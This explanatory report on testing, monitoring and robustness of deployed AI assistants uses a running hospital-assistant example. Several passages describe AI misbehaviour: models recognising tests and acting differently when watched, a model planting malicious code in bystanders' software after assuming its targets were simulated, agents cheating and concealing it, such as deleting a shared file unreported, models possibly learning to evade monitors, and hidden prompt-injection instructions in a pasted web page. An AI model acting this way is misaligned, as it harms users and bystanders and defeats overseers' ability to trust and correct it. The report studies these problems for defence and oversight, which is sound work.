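Replays are harder when a model acts through tools. If the hospital replayed last month's conversations and let a candidate model use the real record system, the candidate could alter a patient's record during the test. OpenAI's researchers avoided this by using another language model to simulate the tools. To forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave, they used this method to replay about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI staff had done with GPT-5.4.

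When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it mistook a bare simulator's session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original session helped partly because it contained real breakdowns, and Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often set off misbehaviour. A simulated record tool that never timed out would be useless for testing the hospital's honesty claim.

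OpenAI has kept using the method. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that a simulation over more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious misalignment flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to share them. They had five OpenAI models each answer about 100,000 of these and compared the results with real use. Nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the true rate, and the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data in the main study. By the failure-free bound, a misbehaviour must occur about 3 times in 100,000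 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

This works surprisingly well for an outside body that wants to know which common failures a chatbot has. It works much less well for failures that involve tools and longer tasks, including invented tool results, where the errors were about 37 times as large. Most WildChat conversations are short, and some are just a greeting. A regulator checking the hospital's honesty claim would therefore need newer conversations in which a chatbot used tools, and public collections of these are scarce.

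### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. It weakens test evidence because the model may behave differently then, and the hospital wants to know how it behaves with patients. Suppose the assistant passes 3,000 staged conversations but recognises 2,700 of them as tests. If its behaviour in those doesn't predict its behaviour elsewhere, the hospital has only 300 useful passes, which bound the failure rate at 1 in 100, and it usually can't tell which 300 they are.

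When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete sessions, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs in the format, such as exam-style questions. A hospital's staged conversations could contain many such signs, including a patient record under the name "Test Patient 14".

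Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In 27% of evaluations for scheming (the covert pursuit of unintended goals), GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0.02% of real conversations. In 62% of those evaluations, it reasoned more generally about how someone might grade or oversee it. Monitors that read the reasoning also judged that such thoughts influenced the model's decisions far more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. These measurements depend on the model writing down what affects its choices, so they could miss a model that adjusts its behaviour without mentioning it.

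Such checks may also be getting less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, sees signs that several properties needed to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

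Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a model that misbehaves whenever it believes nothing is real may mistake a real patient for a simulated one. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model recognises the test, since that may be why it behaved well. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem considerably, but the evidence comes from one model, GPT-5.2, and later models may notice differences it missed.

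### The case for a gate before release

Given these limits, the hospital can often reasonably release the assistant after a quick check and estimate its failure rate from live conversations, provided the faults are harmless. If the assistant explains vitamin tablets clumsily, staff can notice and rewrite an instruction with little harm done.

The argument fails when the harm can't be undone, because monitoring can detect a fault only after someone has been exposed to it. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous dose in 1 conversation in 1,000 and pharmacists review a sample every Friday. Up to 140 patients could receive a dangerous answer before the first review, and some could have died by then. A gate, which blocks release unless the system passes its tests, would probably have protected all of them, because 3,000 realistic test conversations have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that common.

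Testing before release matters even more for models that people can download. OpenAI could quickly withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may have copies within hours, and the developer can't withdraw those copies or see what people do with them. It therefore has to learn what it can about the model's dangers before publication. Monitoring afterwards might reveal misuse, but it wouldn't give the developer a way to stop it.

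The worst harms are also the rarest, and testing by sampling can't find them. Any practical test of the kind Deployment Simulation provides will miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations. OpenAI regards the method as a complement to deliberate attacks by testers and to studies of particular severe risks. For those risks, testers can check whether the model can do the harmful thing when experts try as hard as they can to make it. If it can't help make a chemical weapon under those conditions, how often users ask for one matters much less.

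Testing before release can't establish that a severe harm is impossible. The experts may not try the right methods, someone who downloads the model can train it further, and a model that recognises the test might perform below its ability. The developer of a downloadable model can't correct a mistake after release, so doubts about the tests are a reason to delay publication.

Unlike such a developer, the hospital can release the assistant gradually. After the gate, it could open the service to 1% of its patients' conversations, or 200 a day. A fault that appears in 1 conversation in 1,000 would then occur about once every five days, compared with 20 times a day after a full launch. Collecting 30,000 real conversations at that pace would take 150 days, so the hospital would have to decide how long patients who could benefit from the assistant should wait for better evidence.

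## Monitoring a system in operation and reading the result

Using the assistant in 1% of conversations gives the hospital evidence from real patients, which no test could supply. Estimating a failure rate from these conversations is difficult because whatever checks them also makes mistakes.

### What counts as monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define monitoring as any measurement of an AI system once it is at least partly in operation. The definition covers a program that scans every reply and a pharmacist who reads a sample on Fridays, and it applies from the first day of the 1% release. It excludes measurements of society at large, such as how many hospitals use chatbots.

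The report comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rao and colleagues started with 23 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025, which drew 33 federal staff, 26 invited outside experts and 157 members of a larger consortium. They extended their reading to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. Six categories of monitoring came out of this, shown here with an example of each from the hospital:

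| Category | Question | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of answers that give the right dose |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | How often the record tool times out |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether patients understand "take on an empty stomach" |
| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract another patient's record |
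| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether logs meet data-protection rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether patients stop ringing pharmacists they need |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, which leaned towards security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. These factors matter a great deal to the hospital because a patient can misread a correct answer.

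The report sorts the difficulties into gaps (neglected areas), barriers (known obstacles), and open questions. The gaps include a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods, poor sharing of information about incidents, and little research on how people and AI systems change each other over time. The barriers include cost, competitive pressure, a shortage of experts, logs scattered over many computers, and the difficulty of noticing drift, a gradual change in inputs or performance. The open questions are basic, including who should monitor, how often, and how to combine automatic and human checks. NIST's March 2026 summary, *New Report*, presents the categories as a common language for the field.

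All of this comes from what practitioners said and wrote up to mid-2025. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method or estimate how common each difficulty is, so the hospital can use their list to plan but not to choose a product.

The hospital's biggest barrier is a lack of "ground truth", a dependable set of correct answers to compare with. The log supplies most of the answers needed to check the honesty claim, but verdicts on dose advice are often late, expensive or never available.

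### Audits, incident reports and enforcement

One workshop participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship between them as an open question. A workable distinction is that monitoring measures the system repeatedly while it runs, whereas an audit is an examination against stated criteria, usually at one time and by someone independent of the people who run the system. An auditor might spend a week at the hospital checking whether the monitor works, whether staff read its alerts, and whether anyone deleted inconvenient ones.

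Incident reporting depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, which the project collected from public posts and sorted with a language model. It counts 1,566 reports of overeagerness and rates 121 incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't provide a failure rate because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. They are still useful because they describe failures that a designer of monitors might not have imagined.

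Enforcement means making somebody change what they are doing or stop. Without someone who can do that, a monitor only records failures. For example, a regulator could order the hospital to withdraw the assistant, and the monitor's results may be the evidence for that order.

### From the log to a decision

Monitoring begins with a log. For the honesty claim, the hospital needs to log the patient's messages, the replies, every call to the record tool and what it returned, and the versions of the model and instructions in use at the time. Without the versions, staff who see failures rise on Tuesday can't connect them to a change made on Monday. This information is usually spread across different computers, because the record system logs which records were opened, a software firm may store the conversations, and only the developer knows which of its servers produced each reply. The hospital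 should therefore give each conversation one identifier and pass it to all three. Matching by time alone could pair a reply with a record opened during someone else's conversation.

The next decision is which conversations to examine. Software can scan all 20,000, but pharmacists can't read them all, and a random sample is a poor way to find rare faults. In the earlier example, 400 conversations a day come from patients who are dizzy or in pain, and four of those get a dangerous answer. Pharmacists who read 200 conversations a day at random will find a dangerous answer about once every 25 days, but if they read 100 from the 400 and 100 from the rest, they will find about one a day.

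Because the sample is uneven, the hospital has to weight the failures when it counts them. Pharmacists read a quarter of the group of 400, so each failure they find there counts as four, and each failure they find among the rest counts as 196. The hospital also has to sort the conversations before sampling them, and its sorting software may miss some patients who are dizzy.

A simple rule can then judge each conversation where the log is enough to decide. Otherwise, people or another language model have to judge it. Asking the model that misbehaved is not a good substitute. In experiments by UK AISI, models did not consistently admit attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half of the time.

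Patients also supply some judgments, but a workshop participant warned that pop-up surveys tend to reach only the unhappy ones. OpenAI has described a less direct method, in which a reasoning model reads real conversations and looks for signs in users' reactions that a reply did not help, even if the users haven't realised that anything is wrong. This can catch failures nobody thought to list, such as an answer that makes patients ask the same question three times. It is poor at catching false claims to have checked a record, because such claims tend to please the patient.

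Finally, a monitoring result has to lead to action. Workshop participants complained that it is often unclear what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly, and they wanted "deviation thresholds" fixed in advance. The hospital might decide that after one confirmed dangerous dose, a pharmacist phones the patient within the hour and the assistant stops answering questions about that drug. If flags double in a day, an engineer could look for a recent change. These responses come after the patient has read the answer, whereas a runtime guard blocks a reply beforehand. If staff compare a running total with its threshold every day, they need a rule designed for repeated checks, or the total will eventually cross the threshold by chance.

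### What 218 flags mean

Suppose the assistant fails in 0.1% of conversations, and an automatic monitor flags 90% of the failures and 1% of the good conversations. A day's 20,000 conversations then contain 20 failures, of which the monitor catches 18. It also flags about 200 of the 19,980 good conversations. The hospital sees about 218 flags, and only 18 of them, or about one in 12, are real failures.

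Counting every flagged conversation as a failure would give a failure rate of 1.09%, nearly 11 times the true rate of 0.1%. Good conversations outnumber failures 999 to 1, so although the monitor wrongly flags only a small share of them, these false alarms far outnumber the failures.

The hospital can correct for this if it knows the monitor's error rates. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the monitor catches, f the share of good conversations that it flags, and q the share of all conversations that it flags. Flags come from caught failures and from false alarms, so

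q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Collecting the terms in p gives q = f + p × (s − f), and therefore

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

With 218 flags, q is about 0.01089, and the formula gives 0.00089 ÷ 0.89, or 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%.

The correction is accurate only if the value of f is accurate. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 1.1% but the hospital still believes it is 1%. The monitor produces about 238 flags, 20 more than before, and the formula gives a failure rate of 0.21%. The hospital concludes that about 42 conversations a day fail, when the number is still 20. If the true false-alarm rate is instead 0.9%, the formula gives a failure rate slightly below zero, which is impossible, so the hospital can at least tell that something is wrong.

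A mistake about s matters much less than a mistake about f. If the monitor catches 80% of failures and the hospital believes it catches 90%, the estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.089%. Mistakes about f matter more because the hospital subtracts f from a number only slightly larger than f, so a small error in f becomes a large error in what is left.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can easily change by a tenth of a percentage point. An engineer might add an instruction that makes the assistant write "please check your record" more often, and the monitor might wrongly count this as a claim to have checked. An update to the judging model could also change the rate. Staff could then spend a week looking for a new fault in the assistant when there is none.

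If f is about 1%, measuring it to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would require the hospital to run the monitor on about 38,000 conversations that it already knows to be good. Even then, the estimated failure rate could be off by as much as the failure rate itself. Measuring f to within a hundredth of a point would take about 3.8 million conversations.

Even when both error rates are known exactly, the number of flags varies by chance from day to day, so a single day's estimate of 20 failures has a margin of error of about 33 either way. Averaging over 30 days reduces the margin to about 6 failures a day, which is small enough to detect a doubling in failures but not a 20% increase.

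At this scale, checking every flag is better than correcting the total. Pharmacists can read all 218 flags in about 11 hours a day, at three minutes each, and count the 18 real failures. This removes the false alarms, and the hospital can then divide 18 by 0.9 to estimate 20 failures a day. The estimate depends on the pharmacists being right and on the monitor catching 90% of failures. The 90% is difficult to check because the two missed failures are among the 19,782 conversations that the monitor passed. If staff read 3,000 of those and find no failures, the failure-free bound still allows up to 20 missed failures a day, so the monitor could be missing more than half of all failures.

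Engineers can plant known failures instead. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 staged conversations that contain a failure, it probably catches between 83% and 94% of such conversations. Staged failures may be more obvious than real ones, though, for the same reason that staged conversations differ from real patients' conversations.

The honesty claim shows what a monitor can support once someone has done this work. It allows at most 36 false statements in the 90 days, and the assistant mentions a record check 4,000 times a day. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 40 true statements a day, which pharmacists could read in two hours. If the monitor catches 90% of false statements and pharmacists confirm no more than 29 in the quarter, the hospital can be 95% confident that it met the limit. If there were 37 or more false statements, pharmacists would confirm 29 or fewer at most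 about 3% of the time. If the monitor catches only 80%, however, 29 confirmed statements suggest a total of about 36, which is right at the limit.

The monitor therefore needs its own assurance case, smaller than the assistant's but with the same structure. It should state the catch rate and false-alarm rate, the version of the judge, the kinds of conversation and the dates, and it should lapse when any of these changes.

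### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

The best-documented example of monitoring at scale is OpenAI's monitoring of the AI agents its own staff use to write code, which the company described in March 2026. A strong model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads a trajectory, the record of everything the agent saw, reasoned and did in one session, and assigns a severity. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI reported that this monitoring covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic.

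According to IT Brief UK, the system had by then run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories. No trajectory from real use reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour. Two internal teams followed up on these alerts. Overall, OpenAI found that its agents could be too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task, but it had so far seen no sign of motives beyond the task.

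If "tens of millions" means 20 million, moderate alerts came about once in 20,000 trajectories, including the provoked ones. Since there were no top-level alerts, the rate of behaviour that warrants one would be below about 1 in 7 million if the monitor catches all of it, or below about 1 in 670,000 if it catches a tenth. Nobody knows the catch rate for scheming by real agents, because there are no confirmed cases to measure it on.

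OpenAI has some evidence about how often its monitor catches ordinary misbehaviour. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by checking how many fish from one catch turn up in another. If employees had filed 30 reports and the monitor had flagged all 30, it would be reasonable to think that it catches at least 90% of cases like those. But this method works only if the two catches are independent. Employees report conspicuous behaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to detect, and neither count includes misbehaviour subtle enough to escape both.

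A model that judges agents built on the same or a closely related model may share their mistakes or, in the worst case, their motives. But a weaker judge would miss more of the clumsy misbehaviour that makes up nearly everything OpenAI has found. Using several judges of different ages would keep most of the skill and reduce the shared error, though it would require more computation.

Monitors of this type also rely on the agent's written reasoning. Mantas Mazeika of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety told IT Brew (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*) that training may inadvertently teach models to hide what they did, because evading a monitor can be the most efficient way to earn a reward. Rao and colleagues quote a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly less capable model, to keep agents' reasoning readable.

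OpenAI has continued to publish what it finds. *openai shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes company staff on problems with an unreleased model that OpenAI was using internally. Because of what staff observed in operation, the company took the model down for further testing, which slowed its own work somewhat. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

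The hospital can't copy the arrangement directly, because OpenAI owns the model, the computers, the monitor and the agents' work, and its employees can expect the company to look at that work. Almost nobody else who uses AI has that much access.

### Who can see what

With the hospital's assistant, each party sees a different part:

| Party | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Text that passes through its servers, the model's reasoning, serving faults | The hospital's record log, what patients did afterwards |
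| Hospital | Conversations, record log, complaints | Changes to the model's servers, how the model reached an answer |
| Patient | Her own conversation | Whether the assistant opened her record |
| Regulator | Reports it receives, and documents it can demand | Ordinary conversations |
| Outside researcher | Replies to the researcher's own questions, conversations that volunteers donate | Everyone else's conversations, all logs |

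Privacy obligations further limit what developers can see. Pratt and Tanjaya, cited by Rao and colleagues, note that activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can block sharing. A developer may therefore not know how its model is used unless the deployer monitors it and passes the information on. Few deployers have much reason to do so. Workshop participants pointed to a lack of incentives to report incidents, and to information that companies treat as proprietary.

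The hospital also misses some AI use by its own staff. If a pharmacist finds the official assistant slow and asks a chatbot on her own phone, her question won't appear in the hospital's logs.

How long the hospital keeps its logs also limits what it can learn. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, nobody could link a stroke four months later to the reply that praised a patient for stopping her tablets. But if it keeps everything for years, a thief or a curious employee could read thousands of patients' questions about depression and contraception.

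One compromise is to delete the text early and keep a short record of each conversation: the versions in force, whether the reply mentioned a record, whether the tool opened one, and what the monitor concluded. The short record is enough to defend the honesty claim for the whole quarter, but if someone thinks of a new kind of failure in June, they can't search March's conversations for it because the text is gone. The short record isn't anonymous either, because times and details of activity can identify a person even without a name. Rao and colleagues raise this danger about the records of AI agents. Anthropic researchers who built a tool for summarising conversations in bulk call the general problem a trade-off between privacy and granularity.

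If the hospital downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers, it could log everything, and no developer could alter the servers overnight. But the developer would not learn of the hospital's failures, and neither would other hospitals using the same model. If a fault occurred once a month at each of 50 hospitals, each might attribute it to bad luck.

### Outside tests of released models

People without access to a company's logs can still test its products repeatedly as new versions appear. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, and that there are questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

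The most systematic public effort so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on new models as they are released, and publish the results. They keep the test items private so that the items don't end up in training data, but this also means that outsiders can't inspect them.

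One benchmark measures cheating, which researchers call reward hacking: an agent satisfies the check on its work without doing the work properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one, someone asks an agent to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using and finishes without filing a report. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the 20 models' results from Gray Swan, with those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives them:

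| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of this table are very unlikely to be chance, and a hospital choosing a model should take them seriously. Smaller differences could more easily be chance. Gray Swan would need about 8,000 independent runs of each model to tell 0.8% from 1.1% with reasonable confidence, and repeats of one scenario are not independent.

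The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. But users of the first model whose work resembled the bad scenario would encounter cheating far more than 4% of the time.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%", because agents meet temptations to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. Even an agent that has 20 opportunities a day and cheats on only 1% of them will cheat about once every five days. Gray Swan also argues that cheating on small tasks points to larger trouble where the stakes are higher. This is plausible, but a benchmark of ordinary tasks can't confirm it.

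CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, uses a different set of tasks and gives different numbers. It puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 11% and Grok at 78%, IT Brew reports. On both benchmarks, Claude cheats far less than Grok, so that conclusion looks solid. The rankings differ on which models cheat least. On Gray Swan's list, four OpenAI models cheat less than Claude Opus 5.5. On CheatBench, Claude cheats least and the runner-up, Muse Spark 1.3, is at 39%, so any OpenAI model on that list did worse than that. The two benchmarks may have tested different OpenAI versions, but a model's cheating rate also depends on the tasks used to measure it.

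A good result on one property doesn't carry over to another. In Gray Swan's tests of hidden malicious instructions, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a downloadable model. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said that a company that hosts a downloadable model itself needs to know whether reasonable behaviour is built in by default. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, but the poor score it published for Nvidia's model is some evidence that the partnership didn't soften the results.

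A tracker like this can only partly replace the hospital's monitoring. It covers many models, repeats the same tests on new ones, and doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. But Gray Swan doesn't test the hospital's own system, and the 25 scenarios may not include anything like a patient asking about ibuprofen.

The hospital can use the same method, though. Every night it could send the same 300 questions through its own chat window, using made-up patient records, and compare the answers with the previous night's. This would show whether the assistant had changed, but it would not give a failure rate for real patients, who ask other things. If the assistant referred 60 of the 300 questions to a pharmacist every night in January and only 35 on the first night of February, an engineer would know to call the developer in the morning, regardless of that day's flags.

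## Robustness in use

The hospital can use the nightly questions to detect that the assistant has changed, but not to tell whether patients still get safe answers when they misspell a drug's name, argue, or ask about something new. That depends on the assistant's robustness, which is its ability to behave as required when inputs and surroundings vary, including when someone tries to make it fail.

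### Robustness, accuracy, reliability and resilience

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that NIST is now revising, takes its definitions of accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience from an ISO/IEC specification. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances", and NIST adds that a robust system should minimise potential harm even in unexpected settings. A resilient system withstands unexpected events, or at least degrades safely, and then returns to normal.

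If the hospital's assistant gives the right dose for 98% of correctly spelt drug names but only 70% of misspelt ones, it is accurate on correctly spelt questions but not robust. If the record tool stops working for ten minutes at 2 a.m. every day, the assistant is unreliable even when patients spell correctly. It is resilient if it tells patients during those ten minutes that it can't see their records, and recovers when the tool does.

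Taken literally, NIST's definition of robustness would cover an assistant that gave the wrong dose 30% of the time for every spelling, since its performance never varies. A useful claim therefore has to state the behaviour that the system must keep to, as well as the inputs and the period. With the same users, confidence level and list of versions as in the honesty claim, the hospital could write:

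> From 1 April to 30 June, when a drug's name is misspelt, ambiguous or unfamiliar, the assistant will give a dose without establishing which drug the patient means in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations. For each kind of conversation on the hospital's list of hard cases, the limit is 1 in 100.

The separate limit for each kind protects small groups of patients. If questions about rare medicines make up 1% of these conversations and the assistant guesses in 5% of them, those guesses add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, half of what the claim allows.

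The claim requires safe behaviour but not correct answers. NIST notes that accuracy and robustness can conflict, and they do here, because an assistant that sends every doubtful name to a pharmacist is more robust but answers fewer questions correctly.

### Four hard cases

A model that can correct misspellings can also wrongly correct a rare drug name. A patient with Wilson's disease, a rare disorder, may ask about her penicillamine and get an answer about penicillin. The software around the model can make similar mistakes. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches against a UN sanctions list because a misconfigured rule for writing Vietnamese names in plain Latin letters dropped the accent marks.

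A medicine released after the model's training is a different problem, because the model lacks the facts however carefully it reads the question. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) argues that improving the model alone can't solve such cases, because the information lies beyond its training date or its knowledge. The assistant has to look up the leaflet or admit that it doesn't know the drug. Looking it up can also fail, for example if the assistant finds the leaflet for a different strength of tablet.

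Some patients try to persuade the assistant after it declines a request. For example, a man in pain might ask for a higher dose, get a referral, and then ask again, saying he is a nurse. If the assistant gives way to 1% of such requests, someone who asks ten times has about a 10% chance of success. The hospital should therefore count failures by conversation, as its claim does, because counting by reply would make the assistant look about ten times safer.

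Finally, a patient may paste in a web page about a herbal supplement without knowing that the page contains hidden instructions for chatbots to recommend the supplement in place of prescribed tablets. The assistant should describe the page's contents and never follow instructions in it, but a language model receives the page and the hospital's instructions as one stream of text.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 means little for this last case, because the rate depends on how many people try and how skilled they are. It makes more sense to state how much effort the assistant must withstand, as Gray Swan did when it reported how often attacks succeeded within 15 attempts.

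### Checking conversations against the domain

All four cases can arise inside the hospital's operational design domain, which covers adult patients who write in English about medicines on their own list. The hospital also has to detect conversations outside this domain. Engineers can have software check every conversation by reading the patient's age from the login, detecting whether the patient writes in English, and comparing drug names with the patient's list. Each day the hospital can count how many conversations fell outside the domain, and how many of those the assistant answered when it should have handed them to a person.

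Some requests are easy to exclude. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for internet faults for a cake recipe. The father's question about his toddler is harder to exclude because he could pass all the hospital's checks. He is an adult, he writes in English, and paracetamol may well be on his list. Only the words "my little girl" show that the conversation is outside the domain, and software has to interpret their meaning to detect this.

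Experts usually write down a domain early in development, as a list of conditions with ranges. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that the ranges may be evident while the connections between them are almost impossible to define in advance. Their method learns the domain from records of past operation:

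1. Each recorded situation becomes a point, such as a patient aged 70 with eight medicines.
2. Software places a smooth hill around each point. Its height is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 further away.
3. A new situation gets a membership score, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − height) over all the hills. If it stands at height 0.6 on one hill and 0.5 on another, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8.
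4. The situation counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers choose in advance what share of normal situations they are willing to exclude by mistake, and set the threshold from normal records that they held back.
5. If a situation known to be outside scores too high, the software shrinks the hills responsible until it doesn't.

A learned domain has the advantage of excluding rare combinations that a written domain admits. For example, a written domain of "18 to 100 years, 1 to 20 medicines" admits a 19-year-old patient who takes 14 medicines. If the hospital has hardly ever seen that combination, the learned domain excludes her and a pharmacist handles her conversation. But the learned domain also excludes some ordinary conversations by mistake. If the hospital accepts a false exclusion rate of 1%, about 200 ordinary conversations a day will go to pharmacists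 unnecessarily.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation case, where the conditions are numbers. Turning conversations into numbers would take another neural network. This raises a problem similar to the one that led the researchers to leave out neural detectors, which would need their own assurance and their own domain. The method also learns the conditions in which a system has operated, which may include some where it operated badly.

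### Domains for general-purpose models

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending operational design domains from cars to AI in general, including general-purpose models. She argued that nobody can evaluate a general-purpose model's safety without a defined domain, because the model has too many applications, each with its own risks. Her domains have five categories: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise (such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the organisation's assets. Assessors work through combinations of these to find hazards, and assess each intended use separately.

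One objection is that open-ended use has no boundary. People ask a general chatbot about tax, grief and boiler repairs. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, found the same obstacle in research on AI agents. Goals such as "escalate appropriately" can only be partly specified, and an agent's surroundings change too much for testers to hold them constant. Of the 262 papers they mapped, 105 mainly concerned behaviour and only 14 concerned whether results stay valid over time.

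Khlaaf replies that safety engineers have never certified a generic vehicle for every conceivable use. Aviation authorities approve a particular design under particular requirements, and AI assessors likewise don't need to solve the general problem before assessing a particular system.

Assuring a system only for a specified domain works for a hospital that has chosen a use and can refuse others. It works less well for a company that offers a general chatbot, because users decide what to use it for. The company could honestly limit its assurance to tax questions, but the chatbot would still answer questions about grief, so the domain limits harm only if something enforces it.

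Limiting an agent's actions may be more practical than limiting its topics. Tuan and Sanyal define an agent's "operational envelope" by its permissions, its subject areas, rules that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and how independently it may act. Their example is a financial compliance agent that may flag a transaction or file a report but may not approve a loan. People can ask such an agent anything, but it can do few enough things that each can be checked.

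### Detecting a shift in the inputs

Distribution shift is a change in a system's inputs from those in training or testing. An operator can detect it without knowing whether any of the system's answers were right. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, compare each new input with a fixed sample of earlier inputs. For example, the hospital could rank each new patient message by length against December's messages. If new messages keep ranking among the longest, that is evidence of a change.

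Many detectors add new inputs to the reference sample as they run. This weakens them, because the sample fills up with the inputs they are meant to detect. Kuang and Xia avoid this by keeping the sample fixed, and they control false alarms no matter how often someone checks the results. They also prove that a fixed sample limits how well any test of this kind can perform. If the hospital saved only 200 messages in December, monitoring for longer in spring can't make up for the small sample.

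A shift in inputs need not cause harm. For example, questions about antibiotics may double in winter, and the assistant may still answer them well. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests on inputs can therefore be too sensitive and lead to needless retraining.

Harm can also occur without any shift. If a regulator halves the maximum dose of a drug, patients will ask the same questions, but the old answer will be dangerous. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when models worked with the history of a long dialogue, their accuracy fell within the first 20 turns even though the tasks got no harder. Their replies became more alike but stayed coherent, so a monitor for drops in coherence would have missed the failure. The fall disappeared when the models worked from a verified state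 instead of the dialogue history, so the hospital might benefit from rebuilding the assistant's information from the patient's record at each turn.

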